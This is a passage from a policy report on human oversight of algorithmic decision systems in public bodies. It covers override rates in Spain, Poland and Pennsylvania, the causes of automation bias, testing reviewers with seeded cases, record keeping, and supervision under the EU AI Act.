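The other 5% consists only of cases in which an officer thought a woman was in more danger than the system had calculated, because the rules allowed officers to raise a risk level but not to lower it. An officer who thought a level was too high had to leave it unchanged, and the records would count this as agreement.

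Officers had many opportunities to raise a risk level, since about 87% of active cases in 2021 were in the two lowest categories. In a 2018 case, a psychologist in Castellón reported her husband's threats and had recordings in which he said that they would all end up dead. The officer's report rated the risk as low. A judge relied partly on that assessment when refusing to stop the father from seeing their two daughters, and seven months later the father killed both girls. The officer could have changed the assessment, and the judge may have assumed that the officer had thought about it.

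We cannot tell from cases like this how often officers should have raised the risk level. The *Times* found that dozens of women had been murdered after the system rated them at low or no risk. But according to the psychologist in charge of VioGén, only about one in 10,000 women who report an attack is later killed, so even an excellent officer could not predict most of these deaths. Repeat assaults are much more common and would be a better basis for judging the officers' decisions.

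The sources offer several reasons why officers so rarely intervened. Eticas cites observations that officers relied on the system more when the pandemic increased their workload. AlgorithmWatch reports criticism that few had enough training in violence against women. In 2017, one of the two national forces had 654 specialists nationwide, fewer than one per police station. Sanz Gallardo adds anchoring, the tendency to interpret later information in light of the first figure one sees. She also points out that each level came with a set of police measures, so changing the level meant changing the whole response.

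In January 2025, the government announced a revised system, VioGén 2. It no longer has a "no risk" category, and officers must enter more information about the woman's situation. Some women also receive a personal protection plan. Sanz Gallardo thinks these changes give officers more room to use their own judgment. She may well be right, but the 95% figure describes the old system, and she gives no figure for the new one. If the new scores are more accurate, officers could agree with them just as often and be right more often.

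### Poland: fewer than one change in a hundred

Until 2019, advisers in Polish job centres used a system that sorted jobseekers into three groups, called profiles. The adviser entered a jobseeker's personal details, interviewed the person at a computer and chose from set answers. Each answer scored between 0 and 8 points, according to GISWatch, a civil society publication on digital rights, and the total determined the person's profile. People in the third profile, about a third of those profiled, had the most serious difficulties, and in practice they were offered little help.

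The government had intended the profile as advice, and the software allowed advisers to refuse it. Early statistics showed that they did so in just under 1 in 100 cases, according to AlgorithmWatch's *Poland*. Most advisers lacked the time to consider the result in detail. They also feared trouble with their supervisors if someone later questioned the decision.

The rules also made it difficult to change someone's category, according to an article published by HIIG, a Berlin internet research institute. The ministry advised staff to hide the questionnaire and its set answers from the person they were interviewing, according to *Changing social citizenship through information technology*. This made it harder for that person to notice a wrong answer and ask for a correction.

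Trust in the system probably does not explain the low figure. In an official evaluation, 44% of job centres called profiling useless in their daily work, and 80% wanted the system changed. Many advisers must have accepted results they did not value.

Practice also varied between job centres. In many, the computer-generated profile was effectively the decision, while in others it was one part of a broader assessment. Sometimes staff adjusted the result to what the unemployed person wanted. They could easily do this without refusing a profile, because they matched the person's interview answers to a fixed list of options. The question about the main obstacle to finding work, for instance, had 22. An adviser who picked a different option could obtain a different profile, and the statistics would not show an override.

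Sztandar-Sztanderska (2025), in *How Context Matters*, used the Polish system to identify factors in policy, organisation, professional practice and technology that shape oversight by front-line staff. Her approach suits the Polish evidence better than an explanation based only on how people think, since the same software led to different behaviour in different offices.

Officials rarely overrode the system, but other institutions still checked it. Poland's Supreme Audit Office found it ineffective and potentially discriminatory. In 2018 the Constitutional Court ruled against it on the narrower ground that parliament, not the government, should have specified which data the system could use. The government then abolished it.

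### Pennsylvania: staff who noticed faulty scores

Child welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, did much better. When someone calls the county's hotline to report possible abuse or neglect, a screening worker decides whether to investigate. Since 2016 the worker has seen a risk score from 1 to 20. A technical fault made some scores wrong while the system was in use, which gave researchers a rare chance to see how officials respond to real errors.

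De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, calculated what the scores should have been and compared them with those staff had seen. Staff were less likely to follow the system when the score was wrong, even where overriding it required a supervisor's approval, though they did not catch every error.

The screening workers could do this because they had other information. A screening worker has heard the caller's account and can look up the family's history, so a low score for a child in obvious danger will seem odd to her. The Polish adviser had interviewed the unemployed person and also had information that the system lacked. The two cases therefore probably differ less in what staff knew than in what their organisations expected them to do with that knowledge. In Allegheny, the decision to investigate was still recognisably made by the screening workers.

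Reviewers of airline passenger data, whose work the Court of Justice examined in 2022, rejected at least five out of six automated matches. Their whole job was to check matches, and nobody expected them to agree with the system.

### How to read an override rate

An override rate is the share of a system's outputs that operators change or reject. It was about 5% in Spain, under 1% in Poland and over 80% for airline passengers. These rates are easy to collect and popular with managers and journalists, but they can't be interpreted without knowing how often the system is wrong.

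In the benefits office, 1,920 of the 2,520 flags in a year are wrong, so a perfect reviewer would reject 76% of them. Suppose the officials reject 5%, or 126 flags. Even if all of those rejections are correct, the officials have caught less than 7% of the wrong flags, and 1,794 remain. If each uncorrected flag leads to a suspension, 1,794 people lose their payments by mistake.

A 5% override rate could be ideal for a very accurate system. If only 126 of the 2,520 flags were wrong, a perfect reviewer would reject exactly those 126. An official who rejected 126 flags at random would have the same override rate but catch only about six of the errors.

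| System and reviewers | Flags rejected | Wrong flags rejected | Correct flags rejected | Wrong flags left standing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 76% of flags wrong, every rejection correct | 126 (5%) | 126 | 0 | 1,794 |
| 76% of flags wrong, rejections at random | 126 (5%) | 96 | 30 | 1,824 |
| 5% of flags wrong, every rejection correct | 126 (5%) | 126 | 0 | 0 |
| 5% of flags wrong, rejections at random | 126 (5%) | 6 | 120 | 120 |
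| 76% of flags wrong, rejections at random | 1,920 (76%) | 1,463 | 457 | 457 |

The last row shows that a high rejection rate proves no more than a low one. These officials reject exactly as many flags as a perfect reviewer would, but 457 of those rejections are wrong, and 457 eligible claimants still face suspension.

An override rate can therefore show only that oversight is failing, not that it works. If *w* is the share of flags that are wrong and *r* is the override rate, then at least *w* − *r* of all flags are wrong and still stand. For the benefits office, that is 76% minus 5%, or about 71% of all flags. When *r* is at least *w*, the calculation gives no information about missed errors. The office can learn *w* only by independently checking a sample of flags, because the officials' own decisions are what it wants to judge.

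An average can also hide large differences between officials. Eticas describes the Spanish figure as 95% of cases in one place and 95% of officers in another, which are different claims. If ten officials at the benefits office shared the 2,520 flags equally, an overall rejection rate of 5% could mean that each rejected about 13. It could also mean that one official rejected half of hers and the other nine rejected none, in which case a claimant's outcome would depend more on which official handled the file than on what was in it.

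A difference in override rates between groups of claimants can point to selective adherence but does not prove it. Suppose officials reject 10% of flags on claimants with Dutch surnames and 5% of flags on claimants with Moroccan surnames. They may be readier to believe the system about the second group, or the system may be more accurate for that group, in which case they should reject fewer flags there. To distinguish these explanations, the office needs to know how many flags were wrong in each group.

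Finally, someone has to check what the override rate counts. In Spain, it left out every case where an officer thought the risk level was too high. In Poland, it left out results that advisers influenced by choosing different answers. A benefits office's rate would have a similar gap if officials could "accept" a flag and then quietly let the payment continue.

### Why officials agree with the system

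Automation bias is the most common explanation for low override rates, but studies of officials support it less than its popularity suggests. The Dutch civil servants followed an algorithm less often than they followed human experts, and the police officers did not follow advice blindly. In Poland, many job centres had a low opinion of the system, yet their staff almost never overrode it. Some automation bias surely exists in public offices, particularly a failure to look for contrary evidence, which these experiments did not test. Still, a manager who sees a low override rate should not assume that her staff trust the system too much.

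Workload explains more of officials' reliance on automated advice. In Poland, lack of time was the main reason for accepting results, and in Spain officers reportedly relied on the system more when they were busier. An official with four minutes for a file has to take something on trust, and accepting the system's flag is quickest. The outcome alone does not show whether she was biased or in a hurry, and with more time she might behave quite differently.

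Fear of blame can affect even an official with plenty of time. If she confirms a wrong flag, she made the same mistake as the system, and her manager can hardly call it reckless. If she rejects a flag and the claimant turns out to be ineligible, the mistake is hers alone. The Polish advisers worried about this. The same fear could lead to more overrides elsewhere. A Spanish officer who leaves a woman's risk rating at low might expect criticism if her partner attacks her again, so fear of blame alone should have led officers to raise ratings often. They rarely did, perhaps because the official score protected them from criticism whatever happened.

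Rules that restrict overrides have the clearest effect when they forbid them altogether, as in Spain. Less strict rules discourage officials to differing degrees. In Poland, the rules made it difficult to change a profile, and advisers rarely did so. Allegheny's staff sometimes needed a supervisor's approval, yet they still resisted faulty scores. A supervisor who regularly approves overrides may even reassure staff by sharing the responsibility. Requiring approval does the most harm where officials already expect trouble for disagreeing.

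Officials may also agree with a system because it is usually right. Critics tend to give this too little attention, since an official who often overrode a good system would do damage. In 2017, VioGén's developers tested how likely it was to give a higher score to a woman whose partner attacked her again than to a woman whose partner did not. The probability was between 66% and 80%, compared with 50% for guessing. That is useful, and AlgorithmWatch considers it respectable compared with some cancer screening tests. But the system still ranked between one in five and one in three such pairs of women in the wrong order, so its accuracy does not justify accepting 95% of scores without a close look.

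Officials in the benefits office confirm 95% of the flags even though three-quarters are wrong, so justified trust cannot be the reason. The manager could check whether the confirmation rate rises in quiet weeks, which would suggest workload is the cause, or differs between teams with the same software and caseload, which would suggest their supervisors are. If officials say privately that the flags are poor but confirm them anyway, her office resembles the Polish job centres, and a course on automation bias is unlikely to change much.

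## Setting up oversight and testing whether it works

Once the manager of the benefits office knows why her officials confirm so many wrong flags, she can change the conditions in which they work. Two public bodies offer practical guidance. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which supervises how EU institutions handle personal data, has a *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) that those institutions can use to rate their own oversight arrangements. It builds on the EDPS's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), the *TechDispatch* discussed earlier. Spain's AI agency, AESIA, suggests measures for each paragraph of Article 14. None of this guidance binds a city, but it covers most of what the office has to arrange.

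### Written authority to override

The EDPS recommends that operators' task descriptions state explicitly that they may override the system. AESIA expects the deployer to decide how much autonomy the system has and to document the corresponding procedure. In AESIA's example of granting aid, the system proposes an amount, and a public official examines each application and sets the final amount. The benefits office could write that an official may reject any flag without seeking approval, and that payment then continues.

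Even an expert reviewer can do little without such authority. In 2020 the English exams regulator, Ofqual, used an algorithm to standardise school grades, and about 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. According to the EDPS, Ofqual's external advisory group had no power to change how the regulator applied the algorithm. Reviewers who have formal authority may also not be free to use it. In Poland, some local managers discouraged or forbade overrides because they feared scrutiny from higher up.

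The manager can check for this by asking several officials separately who is allowed to reject a flag and how. If their answers differ, the written rule is not working.

### Time for each case

The EDPS recommends a maximum workload for each shift, no other tasks during oversight work, and breaks after high-stakes or distressing decisions. It does not set a number of minutes for each decision. The Dutch Data Protection Authority's *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), a consultation draft, explains that no single figure would suit every decision. It suggests going through the process several times with the reviewers to see how long they need. Digital Government's *Practical guidelines for algorithmic decision-making* (2025), a Dutch government notice, reports that the authority had developed guidelines on the subject by the end of July 2025.

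For the benefits office, the choice of time per case makes a large difference to both cost and quality.

| | 30 minutes a flag | 5 minutes a flag |
|---|---|---|
| Work in a year (2,520 flags) | 1,260 hours | 210 hours |
| Work on an average day | About 5 hours | About 50 minutes |
| What the official can check | Identity, tax record, bank statements and medical letters; she can also phone the claimant and write reasons | Whether the name and date of birth match, and whether the income figure is for the right month |
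| What she will probably miss | Facts that are not in the file and that the claimant does not mention | Anything deep in a long file, and the claimant's side of the story |

At 30 minutes a flag, the work takes up about four-fifths of a full-time job. To save time, an official could first spend five minutes on every flag and clear those that were obviously wrong. She could not suspend a payment without a full review. If the quick check cleared 1,000 flags, the other 1,520 would take 760 hours at 30 minutes each. With 210 hours for the quick checks, the total would be 970 hours instead of 1,260.

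Performance targets can weaken human oversight, as they did in Australia's Robodebt scheme. Between 2016 and 2019, the scheme compared welfare recipients' declared income with tax data and issued debt notices when the figures differed. According to the EDPS, staff were formally responsible for checking the notices, but many processed them without proper review, partly because performance targets rewarded volume over accuracy.

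Time stamps are the best way to detect this failure. The manager should check the whole spread of review times, because an average of 15 minutes can mean that officials spend 29 minutes on half the files and one minute on the rest.

### Training on the system's known errors

The EDPS recommends exercises based on cases the system is known to have got wrong. The organisation should add lessons from later mistakes and reconsider its oversight procedure whenever the system changes, because an update can make earlier training obsolete. AESIA adds that an organisation should assess what people have learned. It also proposes that providers build in a "forced error" mode, which deliberately produces some wrong outputs. In its aid example, the system suggests an amount that does not fit the family's income and needs, and the official has to notice the error, mark it as wrong and enter the right range.

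Letting people experience a system's failures directly during training has better support than giving them general warnings. The EDPS cites research in which such experience reduced automation bias. In the hiring and lending experiment, the warning about discrimination had little effect.

Feedback also seems to help. *Human Oversight Done Right* (Walter, 2023) reports an online experiment by Walter and two colleagues. When participants received a simple explanation of a biased algorithm, more of them recognised the bias, but their decisions did not improve on average. Participants who received feedback on their past decisions got better at recognising the bias and made better decisions. Walter expects feedback to work best where the algorithm, task, data and reviewer stay the same, so officials may have to learn again after an update.

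The benefits office could give each official 20 closed files with known errors and tell her the right answer after each one. The training has failed if officials still miss the same type of error afterwards or cannot say roughly how many flags are right.

### The screen and the effort of saying no

The EDPS recommends testing the interface with the people who will use it. Override buttons should be easy to reach, reasons should be in plain language, and the screen should hide sensitive data that the reviewer does not need. The Dutch Data Protection Authority warns that a red risk score can suggest fraud before the official has read anything. Alphabetical order can also matter, because officials who work through claimants sorted by town are more likely to investigate people in Amsterdam than people in Zoetermeer.

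The order in which information appears affects experts too. In a *Radiology* experiment cited by the EDPS, 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with AI suggestions. Radiologists at every level of experience were significantly less accurate when the suggestions were wrong. The EDPS therefore suggests that operators record their own judgment before they see the system's, where time allows.

At the benefits office, this would not work well if every file the official received had a flag, because she would know the system's result before opening the file. The Dutch Data Protection Authority suggests adding randomly chosen cases that the algorithm did not select. If the office mixed 500 unflagged claims a year with the 2,520 flagged ones, about one file in six would have no flag. The screen could hide the flag until the official had recorded a first view.

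Rejecting a flag should also take no more work than accepting it, because people in the labelling experiment described earlier were less likely to correct wrong suggestions when it took extra effort. An easily accessible reject button solves only part of the problem, since much of the work may be filling in the form that follows. The EDPS's guidance could add to this work. Its checklist provides for recording and analysing all overrides, and its paper notes that operators may have to explain why they reject an output. AESIA has a better approach, in which the system logs both its own proposal and the person's final action.

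A manager can test whether accepting and rejecting a flag take equal effort by timing both. If rejecting takes four minutes longer, officials who correctly reject all 1,920 wrong flags will spend an extra 128 hours a year doing so.

### Protection from blame

After a failure, the EDPS recommends a root-cause analysis, working back through each step to find out what went wrong and why. The aim is to correct the process instead of blaming the person at the screen. The EDPS paper cites the researcher Madeleine Elish, who calls someone blamed in this way a "moral crumple zone", because they protect the system by taking the blame, much as a car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the impact.

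AESIA's advice on automation bias instead emphasizes that the people who interact with the system should know they have final responsibility. This might make a complacent official more careful, but an official who already worries about getting into trouble may decide that agreeing with the system is safer.

A handbook for staff in Poland's job centres said that the system recorded every change. One adviser recalled a trainer warning staff not to correct profiles because the ministry would check and they would have to explain themselves. The Dutch Data Protection Authority concludes that an organisation should not punish reviewers for mistakes, though it must still be able to assess the quality of their work.

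The benefits office could promise in writing that an official who follows the procedure and records her reasons will not face discipline for wrongly rejecting a flag. It should also treat a wrongful suspension as seriously as a missed irregularity. The protection is failing if officials complain to each other about bad flags but do not record them, or if they reject fewer flags after a manager reprimands someone.

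### Escalation and a stop procedure

Officials need a way to settle doubts they cannot resolve alone. The EDPS recommends a documented procedure for disagreements between reviewers, or between a reviewer and a system that reports high confidence, with a tie-breaker and access to senior management. It also recommends "stop-the-line" authority, which lets an operator pause the whole system without fear of reprisal if she suspects a general fault. At the benefits office, any official could pause flagging, and the senior official responsible for the system would decide within a day whether to restart it.

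AESIA considers a means of immediate deactivation necessary whatever the system's level of autonomy, along with a plan for keeping the service running. While the flagging system is off, benefits officials could review 210 randomly chosen claims a month, the same number they usually review. If 4% of all claims are ineligible, they would find about eight ineligible claims instead of the 50 that the system flags. A month's halt would therefore leave about 42 more ineligible claims undetected but avoid about 160 wrong flags. A manager can see from these figures that stopping the system is tolerable.

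People can also lose the ability to work without a system. In 2009, Air France Flight 447 crashed into the Atlantic after ice blocked its speed sensors and the autopilot disengaged, killing all 228 people on board. The EDPS notes that the pilots lacked adequate training for flying manually in that situation. Benefits work leaves more time to recover, but the office should still hold a yearly drill in which officials stop the system and decide claims by hand. If someone does not know whom to call, or flags keep appearing after the system is stopped, the procedure needs fixing.

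### Checking claims without a flag

These arrangements improve the review of flagged claims, but 200 of the 17,480 claims that the system does not flag are ineligible. If officials examine 500 unflagged claims at random, they should find about six ineligible ones (500 × 200 ÷ 17,480 = 5.7). At 30 minutes per claim, this takes 250 hours, or more than 40 hours for each ineligible claim found.

Officials use the sample to estimate how many claims the system misses. If they find six missed claims in the sample, the best estimate for all unflagged claims is 210, with a plausible range from about 80 to 450. The office can then tell whether the system misses hundreds of claims or thousands, but it could not detect an increase from 200 to 250 the following year.

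The EDPS recommends sampling decision logs at a defined rate and gives 10% as an example. At the benefits office, this would mean 2,000 files, which would take 1,000 hours to review in full. But a fixed percentage is a poor guide to sample size, because precision depends mainly on the number of files sampled. In a small office with 300 claims a year, 10% would be 30 files, too few to reveal anything but a very common fault.

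The EDPS also recommends using representative samples to check whether a system treats groups differently, and reviewing high-risk or low-confidence cases more closely. If 5% of unflagged claims come from people with irregular earnings, a random sample of 500 will include only about 25 such claims. The office could draw another 100 from that group, as long as it gives each claim from the group less weight when it estimates the overall figure.

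### When a second reviewer helps

Suppose each official misses 30% of wrong flags. Adding a second official reduces the share that both miss to 9% (30% of 30%), but only if their errors are independent. In practice, the second official is often more likely to miss a wrong flag if the first one missed it. Both may trust the same tax record, or the second may see her colleague's signature and check less carefully.

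| Of the wrong flags that the first official misses, the second also misses | Wrong flags that both miss | Wrongful suspensions a year |
|---|---|---|
| 30% (independent errors) | 9% | 173 |
| 60% | 18% | 346 |
| 100% (no better than one official) | 30% | 576 |

The EDPS describes two ways to organise review by a second person. In a sequential review, the second person sees the first decision and confirms or challenges it, which suits cases where there is time to reflect. In a parallel review, each person decides without knowing the other's view. To catch wrong flags, the office should hide the first official's conclusion from the second, even if the second review happens a day later. The AI Act's two-person rule for biometric matches likewise requires separate verification, and the draft standard on human oversight has a clause on independence. The second official would help most if she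 used different evidence, for example by phoning the claimant.

The EDPS recommends that more than one person independently check decisions with legal effects, such as stopping a benefit. If the first official confirms all 600 correct flags and 576 wrong ones, the second has 1,176 proposed suspensions to review, which takes 588 hours at 30 minutes each.

A second reviewer can also cause the office to miss more ineligible claims. If each official independently rejects 10% of correct flags by mistake, and either can prevent a suspension, together they will reject 19%, and the office will keep paying 114 ineligible claims instead of 60. The tie-breaker can resolve some of these cases, and the office can use a record of disagreements to check whether the second official is adding anything. If she almost never disagrees, the office should find out why before it pays for another year of double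 review.

### Checklists, experiments and legal proof

The manager still has to find out whether the arrangements work. Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, contrast two ways to test this. In one, an auditor works through a checklist, asking for example whether someone has told the overseer about automation bias, whether she has had training, and whether there is a stop button. This is quick and cheap, but the office could pass every check while its officials missed most of the wrong flags.

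The alternative is an experiment in which overseers monitor the system for a set time and researchers record whether the overseers notice and correct bad outputs. Researchers can also compare different screens or working conditions. This gives direct evidence, but it requires experts in psychology or human-computer interaction, and results from one setting may not apply in another. It is also unclear how often an organisation should repeat the test, for instance after each software update or change of staff.

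Langer and colleagues suggest adding an experiment when a checklist does not give clear enough results. The benefits office should not wait for unclear results, because a perfect checklist can hide the problem. It should run at least a small test even if every item looks fine, and set the pass mark beforehand. Langer and colleagues warn that, without concrete standards, an organisation can justify almost any arrangement afterwards as the best possible.

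The office also has a legal reason to test. In *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) argue that because Article 14 requires effective oversight, an organisation should assess whether its measures against automation bias work. They also explain why the bias would be hard to prove in court. A single wrong decision is rarely enough evidence, since the official may have made an ordinary mistake. Researchers could re-enact the process as an experiment, but this would probably cost too much and take too long.

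A court would also need to know what the unbiased decision would have been, and people sometimes disagree about that. Laux and Ruschemeier describe a hiring system whose provider considers it fair if each group's selection rate is at least 80% of the highest group's rate. If the system selects four of ten men and three of ten women for interview, the women's rate is 75% of the men's, which fails the provider's test. But an overseer might reasonably see no unfairness, because selecting one more woman would make the rates equal. EU equality law does not adopt the provider's formula. The benefits office can usually establish whether someone was entitled to a payment, but it faces the same difficulty in judging whether its flags are fair to different groups.

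For now, Laux and Ruschemeier consider expert testimony the most practical form of proof. An expert could examine what the office told its overseers about automation bias and check time stamps for signs of inattention. Good test results would help the office in such a dispute, but a decision can still count as solely automated under the GDPR even if the provider and the deployer meet their oversight duties under the AI Act.

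### A test with seeded cases

A seeded case is a test case with a known error that the office places among other cases to see whether reviewers catch it. It measures what an override rate cannot, namely how many wrong flags officials let through. The benefits office could set up a test as follows:

1. Choose a pass mark, for example that officials must miss fewer than 10% of wrong flags.
2. Take closed files in which the office has established the right answer, remove personal details, and prepare 60 with wrong flags. Use errors that really occur, such as another person's earnings, an outdated income figure or a hospital letter deep in the file.
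3. Add 20 files with correct flags, so that an official cannot pass by rejecting everything. Three-quarters of the flags are then wrong, as in the real caseload.
4. Have officials review the files under normal conditions, with the usual screen and time limit.
5. Ask someone outside the team to score the results.

The test takes 40 hours of officials' time if they spend 30 minutes on each file.

The more wrong flags the test includes, the lower the miss rate it can rule out. If officials missed 10% of wrong flags, the chance that they would catch 29 out of 29 would be 0.9^29, or about 4.7%. A perfect score on 29 cases therefore rules out a miss rate of 10% or more at 95% confidence. If officials miss one, the office needs 46 cases to reach the same conclusion. To rule out a miss rate of 5% or more, officials would have to catch 59 out of 59.

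Suppose officials miss 12 of the 60 wrong flags. The best estimate of the miss rate is 20%, and the 95% confidence interval runs from about 12% to 32%. The office has failed its own test, because even the lower end is above 10%. With 1,920 wrong flags in a year, the best estimate is 384 wrongful suspensions, and the range is about 230 to 610.

The pass mark needs a justification. A miss rate of 10% would still mean 192 wrongful suspensions a year. The office might accept this if it contacts every claimant before payment stops and can restore a payment within a day, but not if a correction takes three months.

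Walter proposes comparing the outcomes under human oversight with those that would have resulted without it. Suppose the officials also reject 2 of the 20 correct flags, or 10%. Over a year, their review would prevent 1,536 of the 1,920 wrongful suspensions that would follow if every flag stopped a payment, but the office would keep paying 60 ineligible claims that the system had correctly flagged. Their review is therefore useful, although they failed the test. Walter wanted such tests to be mandatory for high-risk systems, but the final Article 14 does not require them.

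The office should also look at which cases officials missed. If all 12 misses came from the 15 files with a buried hospital letter, officials check tax records well but read long files poorly. If one official made nine of the 12 misses, the overall rate is a poor guide to her colleagues' performance, and the interval understates the uncertainty. The test also cannot show how officials would handle a type of error that nobody thought to include.

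If two officials separately review the same 60 files and each misses 12, the office can also check whether their errors are independent. If they are, the two should have only two or three missed files in common. If they have nine in common, adding the second official's review gives little extra protection.

### Seeding a live caseload

Officials who know they are taking a test will probably read more carefully than usual. This is an argument for placing seeded cases among real ones, but the guidance differs on whether organisations should do so.

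AESIA would allow its forced-error mode only in test environments, because deliberate errors in a live system could cause real errors. The Dutch Data Protection Authority suggests repeated "mystery shopping", in which the organisation introduces misleading data or outputs to check whether reviewers notice. The EDPS also recommends regular tests with simulated anomalies, provided the tests do not harm operators' performance or affect individuals.

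Airport security software inserts fictional images of threats into X-ray screening at unpredictable moments, then shows the screener at once whether she spotted them. The EDPS gives this as an example of how to keep operators alert. A screener's mistake about a fictional image does little harm if the software corrects it immediately. But if a benefits office tested an official by putting a false flag on a real claim, and the official didn't catch the error, the claimant could lose money needed for rent.

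The office should therefore never falsify a real person's flag or file. It could create fictional claimants whose reference numbers the payment and letter systems reject, and tell the official the answer as soon as she has recorded her decision. It must also keep these cases out of its statistics and any data the provider uses to retrain the system.

Reviewing fictional cases takes time away from real claimants. Five a month would use 30 hours a year, a little over 2% of the time for reviewing flags, which seems reasonable for learning how many errors reviewers miss.

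The Dutch Data Protection Authority warns that monitoring can make reviewers less willing to question an algorithm openly. The office should tell officials that it uses seeded cases, though not when, and agree with their representatives on how it will use the results. If managers used a single missed case in a performance review, officials might start rejecting flags just to be safe, and the test would make their reviews worse.

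### Records that show what the reviewer saw

An auditor, or an authority that inspects the office later, can judge a decision fairly only by reconstructing what the official knew when she made it. For each reviewed claim, the office should be able to retrieve:

- the version of the system and the threshold in use that day;
- the data that the system used, as they stood at the time;
- the score, flag and explanation as they appeared on the screen;
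- the documents available to the official, and which ones she opened and when;
- her first view, if she recorded one before seeing the flag;
- the system's proposal, her final decision and her reasons, whether or not she agreed;
- any second review, disagreement or escalation, and who settled it; and
- what happened next, including letters, payments, appeals and corrections.

The second item is easy to overlook. If the tax office corrects a claimant's record in May, an auditor who opens it in June will not see why the official confirmed the flag in April. The office needs a copy of the old record or a reliable history of changes. It can keep each version of the interface and the data that filled it instead of a screenshot of every page.

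The office should also keep records that are not tied to a single claim, such as training results, changes to the threshold, test results and every use of the stop procedure. The EDPS recommends regular internal audits of decision logs and an independent external audit that includes the operators' role. The external audit should sample different types of outcome, so an auditor would look at flags that officials accepted as well as those they rejected.

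These records can show that a document was open for ten minutes, but not that the official was reading it. A very short review is stronger evidence that the official didn't read the file properly, since nobody can read 40 pages in 20 seconds. Detailed logging is also a way of monitoring employees, so the office should restrict access to the logs and explain what it will use them for.

### What to do if the test fails

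The office should start with the people the failure may already have harmed, without waiting for them to appeal. At a miss rate of 20%, last year's officials would have confirmed 384 wrong flags along with up to 600 correct ones. Another team could recheck all 984 suspensions in 492 hours, restore payments where necessary and tell claimants what happened.

Walter recommends not relying on human oversight if tests show that it fails to prevent harm. For the benefits office, this means flags should not lead to suspensions until officials pass the test. Their review is better than none, but their miss rate is higher than the office considered acceptable when it set the pass mark.

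The office should decide what to change based on why officials let errors through. If officials overlook letters in long files, the office can give them more time or show medical documents first. If they notice errors but confirm the flags anyway, they need authority and protection from blame more than another training course. The office should then repeat the test with new files, because officials will have discussed the old ones.

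Another option is to flag fewer claims. At the higher threshold described earlier, the system flags 976 claims instead of 2,520, and 576 of those flags are wrong. With the same 1,260 hours, officials could spend about 77 minutes on each flagged claim. Even if they still missed 20% of wrong flags, wrongful suspensions would fall from 384 to about 115. However, the system would miss 200 more ineligible claims.

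If officials fail again, the system may be the problem. The EDPS advises against putting a system into production if it needs frequent human intervention to avoid harm. For the benefits office, whether this applies depends on what a flag does. If it only leads an official to open a file, a wrong flag wastes half an hour of her time. If the office treats it as a recommendation to stop payment, officials have to reject three-quarters of the recommendations to prevent harm, and the office should withdraw the system until the provider has improved it.

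## What outside authorities can check

The benefits office chooses the files for its own test, sets the pass mark and scores the results. A manager who wants to keep the system could be lenient at every step, and claimants would not know. An outside authority has less reason to be lenient, and it can give orders to both the system's provider and the office. But it usually hears of a wrong suspension only after the claimant has gone without money, and in mid-2026 many member states had not finished deciding which authority would have this role.

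### Which authority supervises which body

The AI Act assigns supervisors according to what a public body uses its system for. The main rules are in *Article 74*, which the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation that works on AI risk, reproduces online.

| Public body and system | Market surveillance authority |
|---|---|
| Benefits office that flags claims, or city that assigns school places | Whichever authority national law names |
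| Police force that uses facial recognition or risk scores | The data protection authority, or another authority that meets the same conditions |
| Immigration office or border force | The same as for the police |
| Court that uses a system to draft judgments | The same as for the police, but without interfering in judges' work |
| EU institution or agency | The EDPS, except for the Court of Justice when it acts as a court |

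For policing, migration and justice, the conditions mainly require the authority to be independent, with its own staff and budget and freedom from outside instructions. For an authority supervising a benefits office, the Act requires only in general terms that it work independently, impartially and without bias. Hungary has made its Minister for Enterprise Development the market surveillance authority, according to the Future of Life Institute's overview of national authorities, last updated on 17 June 2026. A minister may supervise a software company fairly, but has a conflict of interest when the deployer is an agency of the same government.

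Some systems have two supervisors. If one company makes both a general-purpose AI model and the system built on it, the Commission's AI Office alone supervises the company, with exceptions that include systems for courts. The national authority still supervises the benefits office that uses the system. If the national authority suspects the company of breaking the rules, it can ask the AI Office to investigate. Under the 2026 amendment, the AI Office has up to four months to say whether it will act.

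### What an authority can demand and order

Before anyone files a complaint, the authority has some information from the benefits office's registration, rights assessment and any incident reports, but none of it shows how an official handled a particular claim.

The authority can use the general powers in the Market Surveillance Regulation, a 2019 law on product safety. Article 74 of the AI Act extends these powers to every organisation the Act covers, including deployers. The authority can therefore require the office to hand over its logs, staff instructions and training records, and can inspect the office without notice. It can carry out some of these checks remotely.

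Providers must give the authority full access to their documentation and to the data they used to train and test the system. The authority can obtain source code only if it needs the code to judge whether the system meets the Act's requirements, and only after it has exhausted other tests and audits or found them insufficient. In *There are around 2,000 AI market surveillance authorities in the EU*, the law firm CMS considers even this limited access excessive in most cases, because the code may be enormous, change constantly and be too difficult for most authorities to interpret. The code would also leave much of the benefits office's problem unexplained, since it could show why the system confuses two people with similar names but not why an official with four minutes for the file failed to notice.

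The authority can evaluate a system that may put health, safety or fundamental rights at risk. If it finds a breach, Article 79 of the Act requires it to order the organisation to take corrective action by a deadline it sets, at most 15 working days away. If the organisation does not comply, the authority can restrict the system or take it off the national market. It can also order measures against a system that complies with the Act but still presents a risk.

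Under the Act, withdrawing a system only prevents further supply, so the benefits office could keep using the copy it already has. A recall means returning the system to the provider, taking it out of service or disabling it. A claimant who wants the flagging to stop needs a recall, or an order addressed to the office itself.

A deployer that breaches its duties can face a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. But Article 99 lets each member state decide to what extent authorities may fine public bodies, so the same breach could cost a city a large sum in one country and nothing in another. The European Commission's *Market surveillance authorities under AI Act* confirms that the EDPS can fine EU institutions, and the maximum for most breaches is €750,000. Fining a benefits office may reduce the money available for reviewing claims, so an order to change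 the procedure, with a deadline and a follow-up inspection, would usually help claimants more.

### Bodies that protect fundamental rights

A wrong flag may also be discriminatory, and a market surveillance authority with a background in telecoms or product safety may not recognise this. Article 77 therefore allows the national bodies that enforce fundamental rights, such as equality bodies, ombudsmen and data protection authorities, to obtain information and documents created or maintained under the Act when they need them for their work. If the documents are not enough to establish whether someone's rights were breached, these bodies can ask the market surveillance authority to organise a technical test of the system.

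The 2026 amendment changed how rights bodies obtain documents. Previously, a rights body could request them and had to inform the market surveillance authority. It must now request them from that authority, which must provide access without undue delay and, where necessary, get the documents from the provider or the office. The rights body and the authority must also help each other. According to the amendment's preamble, rights bodies keep any power they have under other laws to question an organisation directly.

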